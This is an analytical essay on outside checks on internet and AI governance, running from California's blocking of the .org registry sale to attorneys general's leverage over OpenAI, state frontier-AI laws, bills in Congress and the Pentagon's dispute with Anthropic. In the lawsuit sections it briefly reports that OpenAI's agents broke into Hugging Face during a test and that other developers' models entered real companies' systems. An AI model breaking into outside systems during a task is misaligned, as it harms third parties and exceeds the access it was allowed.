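Charities and other noncommercial groups have long used .org, which had about 10.5 million names in 2020. The Public Interest Registry, a Pennsylvania nonprofit, runs it for the Internet Society. In November 2019 the society agreed to sell the registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Under the deal, the registry would become a for-profit company and take on a $360 million loan, nearly four times its 2018 revenue. The registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of owner, but ICANN could not unreasonably withhold that consent.

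Opponents feared higher prices and censorship. The contract that ended the .org price caps that summer also let the registry suspend domain names for illegal activity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that a firm with investors to repay might sell that power to people who wanted to silence critics. By EFF's count, 871 organisations and 27,183 people signed its letter against the sale. Protesters gathered outside ICANN's Los Angeles offices in January 2020.

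The registry and Ethos offered to write concessions into the contract. The concessions would limit price rises until June 2027 and create a "stewardship council" that could veto changes to the rules on censorship and personal data. EFF replied that the permitted rises would more than double the price over eight years, and that the registry's board could reject nominees to the council.

On 23 January 2020, the office of Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, subpoenaed ICANN. ICANN kept extending its deadline for deciding on the .org sale, and its board finally planned to decide on 16 April. The Register's *ICANN delays .org sell off after California's attorney general intervenes* (2020) reported that ICANN's staff were pushing for approval, and that its founding chair and first chief executive had written to Becerra urging him to act.

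In a letter to ICANN's chair and chief executive dated 15 April, *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement*, Becerra (2020) wrote that ICANN "must exercise its authority to withhold approval". He objected that nobody knew much about Ethos or its investors, that the loan could force the registry to cut its operations, and that ICANN had chosen the registry in 2002 because it was a nonprofit that answered to noncommercial users. He promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect Californians and nonprofits.

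The next day's entry on the sale in ICANN's *Minutes* (2020) reads "Item removed from agenda". On 30 April the board refused consent. The registry withdrew its request, and the Internet Society announced that it was no longer for sale.

### Whether the letter decided it

Rosenzweig thinks that public opposition alone would not have stopped the sale and that the letter persuaded the board to reject it. EFF credits the campaign against the sale. In ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020), the board called the letter one factor that "does not alone determine or require this outcome". The board also cited the debt, Ethos's lack of experience and its own unwillingness to enforce the registry's promises to its users. The Pennsylvania authorities, who also had to approve the registry's conversion, had not yet ruled.

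The timing supports Rosenzweig. The opposition had been loud since November, and the board had responded by asking questions and extending the deadline. It then took the sale off its agenda the day after Becerra wrote. Domain Incite's *ICANN's .org decision was NOT unanimous, and it was made in secret* calls it plausible that the board had been ready to approve the sale. Even after the letter, two directors voted against refusing the sale, and a third, who sat on EFF's board, abstained. The board also listed Becerra's threat of further action among the grounds that made a refusal reasonable.

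Nobody has published a draft decision or a straw vote from before the letter, so the board may already have been leaning towards refusal. The board first demanded more information from the registry on 9 December, six weeks before the subpoena.

EFF says the outcry in January caught Becerra's attention, and his letter cited objections from 824 nonprofits, several members of Congress, an association of state charity regulators and ICANN's own users' committee. Most likely, the campaign prompted Becerra to act and the board listened because of his legal powers. Rosenzweig accepts that activism mattered, but points out that activists would have had the same influence if the Empowered Community had never existed.

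The community's formal powers played little part. The address registries asked to inspect ICANN's records on the sale, and ICANN refused. The community could not veto the sale because its power over asset sales covers ICANN's own assets, not a registry's. On a mailing list for ICANN's user volunteers, Jonathan Zuck, who now chairs their committee, wrote that he would have preferred the board to approve the sale so that the community could object and everyone could see what happened. In the same discussion, *Sale of .ORG REJECTED*, Leibovitch (2020) replied that the deal would have closed before any objection was resolved.

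Becerra's intervention is the clearest case since 2016 of an outside power helping to change an ICANN decision for good. But it was narrow. In his letter, Becerra also complained about the loss of the .org price caps and a contract that renewed almost automatically, but the caps never came back. Because the sale failed, the registry never had to sign the price limits it had offered. The letter did not mention .com, even though ICANN had agreed less than three weeks earlier to let Verisign raise .com prices.

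Some people who disliked the sale also disliked the remedy. A CircleID article (2020) warned that any company unhappy with a pending ICANN decision could now appeal to a politician, and that ICANN might come under pressure to bend its privacy policies to California law. In *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On* (2020), the Internet Society's chief executive complained that ICANN had proved too susceptible to political pressure. Leibovitch answered that this was the first time in ICANN's history that California had intervened, and that ICANN would have an overseer in any country it moved to. That rarity is reassuring about abuse, but it also means that nobody should count on the attorney general to act regularly. Rosenzweig called the outcome good luck that others could not repeat.

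### Why a state can act against a charity but not a company

A charity has no shareholders to sue directors who mismanage it, and the people it is supposed to help usually cannot sue either, so the law gives that job to the state's attorney general. In California the attorney general supervises charitable trusts and nonprofits, may investigate their transactions, and can sue those that depart from the purposes in their founding documents. ICANN's articles commit it to the "global public interest in the operational stability of the Internet", and Becerra argued that selling .org to an unknown investor would break that commitment. Domain Name Wire (2020) explained that his objection worried ICANN more than the other complaints did because an attorney general who started with .org might go on to examine the rest of its decisions.

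Delaware has a similar rule, under which its attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there, including OpenAI's. Because the OpenAI nonprofit's mission is to make advanced AI benefit everyone, the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies its beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California could also intervene, because its law covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there.

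This authority depends on a charity's purpose and assets, and most AI companies have neither. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia belong to their shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations, but Anthropic was never a charity. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to make such a company pursue its stated benefit. If Anthropic abandoned its mission, an attorney general could not object on the grounds that worked against ICANN. The states have this authority over OpenAI only because its founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015.

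### What the attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began her review in October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. She and Rob Bonta, Becerra's successor in California, pressed the company to reconsider. In 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan and proposed to keep the nonprofit in control. Others had also pressed it, including Elon Musk, who had sued OpenAI, but only the two states could give the company the formal statement it wanted that they would not object.

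They gave it in October 2025, in return for commitments that Delaware announced and California wrote into a contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Besides confirming the nonprofit's right to appoint and remove the company's directors, OpenAI accepted these terms:

| Term | What it allows |
|---|---|
| A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds permit it | OpenAI's own directors, not the state, can stop a model |
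| On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns | A standard against which others can judge the directors |
| 21 days' notice to California before a change of control, a change of mission, a cut in the nonprofit's rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state | California can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and go to court before the change happens |
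| Advance notice to Delaware of significant changes in governance | Delaware can raise objections early |
| Meetings with senior managers every quarter and with the nonprofit's directors twice a year | California can ask questions without a subpoena |
| A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone | California can enforce the terms, and OpenAI cannot withdraw from them |

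The last term makes this agreement firmer than any of the arrangements with outside evaluators, which the companies can end or let expire.

The agreement's one lasting result is that OpenAI dropped a plan that would have removed the nonprofit's control. The continuing powers are untested. As of early December 2026, there were no public reports of the safety committee halting a release, OpenAI giving a 21-day notice, or either state going to court to enforce the terms. California may have gained something from the quarterly meetings, which are private.

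The committee's power to halt a release also comes too late to prevent harm that a model causes before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The committee did have some power over testing, because it may review how the company develops models and can demand precautions.

Critics thought from the start that the deal was too weak, as CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported. In May 2026 a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups asked Bonta to reopen it. According to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), they cited evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission for profit. After the break-in, Bonta opened an investigation, and his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according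 to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarised a Politico report.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The suit's central claim is that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight, so the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, The Wall Street Journal). Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that it had improved its safety since the summer.

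According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), Bonta also accuses the company of making deceptive statements about safety. Neither the deception claim nor the nuisance claim depends on OpenAI's charitable origins. California can sue any business for misleading the public, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and can sue anyone over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as health or safety. If the suit succeeds, the same theory would apply to Google or Anthropic, whose models also entered real companies' systems during tests.

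By early December, no judge had ruled on any part of the suit. OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due, since a defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

Earlier nuisance cases suggest that the state's case against OpenAI could take a long time and that either side could win. In 2000 Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint, and other California cities and counties later joined. They won at trial and largely on appeal, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. Opioid makers did better. In 2021 a California judge rejected a nuisance claim against four of them, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it thought nuisance law was poorly suited to regulating products. OpenAI could make a similar argument. But the state's case is stronger in one respect, because paint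 and pills caused harm after the makers had sold them, whereas OpenAI was running the agents itself.

A nuisance finding would let a judge order OpenAI to change how it tests models, a power no embedded evaluator has. The suit may also help before any verdict, because the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath.

Other states have reacted to the same incident. Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and Pennsylvania's joined a group of 15 states asking the company for answers (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Both are Republicans, while Bonta is a Democrat. A company can't easily wait out that many offices, each with its own elections, although it may have to answer the same questions many times.

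### State laws on frontier developers

Lawsuits address harm after it happens. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law to impose safety duties on frontier developers in advance. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who report dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

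Each company still writes its own framework, but the state can now penalise a developer that breaks its framework or makes misleading statements about it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, though the law doesn't require those reasons to be good. Anthropic had no duty to publish its reasons when it revised its safety policy in May 2025.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers with over $500 million in revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and more for later ones. The legislature passed a stronger bill in June 2025, which barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm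 and set penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the ban's removal from the final law.

Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its duties resemble California's, but from 2028 large developers must also have an independent audit every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first such requirement in any state. Annual audits should make it harder for a company to drop an auditor whose report it dislikes without anyone noticing.

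The fines are tiny beside the companies' revenue. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. If a fine were the only consequence, a company might reasonably treat it as a cost. The reports matter more because an attorney general can use them as evidence in a larger case, investors can read them, and an employee who knows a report is false has legal protection for saying so. None of the three laws lets an official stop a training run or a release.

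Congress could also override state AI laws. In November 2025, the California Attorney General announced that 36 attorneys general had opposed a proposal to do so in the annual defence bill (*Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). The provision did not pass, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

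### Bills in Congress and the charge of capture

Three proposals in Congress would go further than any state has. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. None had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Main limit |
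|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A regulator that can block dangerous models without a general approval system | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | Approval comes at release, after training and internal use |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended harm to third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would take 18 months to start |

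The SAFE AI draft comes closest to the banking supervision that Rosenbacke and colleagues describe, because its evaluators would work for a government that can give orders. It would also settle the liability question that the Hugging Face attack raised and remove the need to stretch nuisance law to cover such cases.

Dario Amodei set out a similar plan in the November essay that announced Anthropic's training delay. He would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but would have a company with a much stronger model wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

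David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain, usually by hampering smaller rivals. There are grounds for suspicion, since Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had all backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown, and executives seldom unite behind rules they expect to hurt them. Outside testing and resident evaluators cost a newcomer nearly as much as an established company, and the established companies employ many of the people who would advise a new regulator. ICANN faced a similar complaint from Altanovo about who rewrote its arbitration rules.

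But the charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. The waiting period would hurt the leader most, since 90 days could use up much of a lead. A revenue threshold like the one in California and New York would spare start-ups. The government's power to block a training run would apply to Anthropic, which has some of the strongest models. The risk of capture is greater in details such as who sets the tests and whether a challenger can appeal. Acting on Sacks's objection would also leave the same companies setting their own rules, as they do now.

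### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Governments can also use their powers to weaken a company's safety limits. In 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise military systems.

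In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing by the full appeals court on 13 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

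A military that relies on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change or withdraw it during a war, but the government could have addressed that by buying from someone else. A risk designation goes further because it can also stop contractors from using the product in their military work. The court treated the developer's ability to restrict or withdraw its model as a danger, but most safety proposals require that ability because a developer needs it to respond when a model turns out to be harmful.

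Like NTIA with ICANN, the Pentagon had leverage because it was a customer. NTIA used its leverage to obtain stricter rules, while the Pentagon used its leverage to resist limits on surveillance and weapons. Mueller argues that states often cause the problems they are supposed to solve, and this case makes his argument look stronger than ICANN's history alone did.

Anthropic could at least take the Pentagon to court, and it won one of the two rulings. Proposals in Congress would give a federal regulator a much stronger power than the Pentagon's, since a developer whose model is blocked can lose its whole business rather than a set of contracts. A statute could limit abuse by naming the dangers that justify a block, requiring written reasons and giving the developer a quick appeal. But judges deferred to the government on national security in the Pentagon case, and a regulator that blocked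 a model would probably also cite national security.
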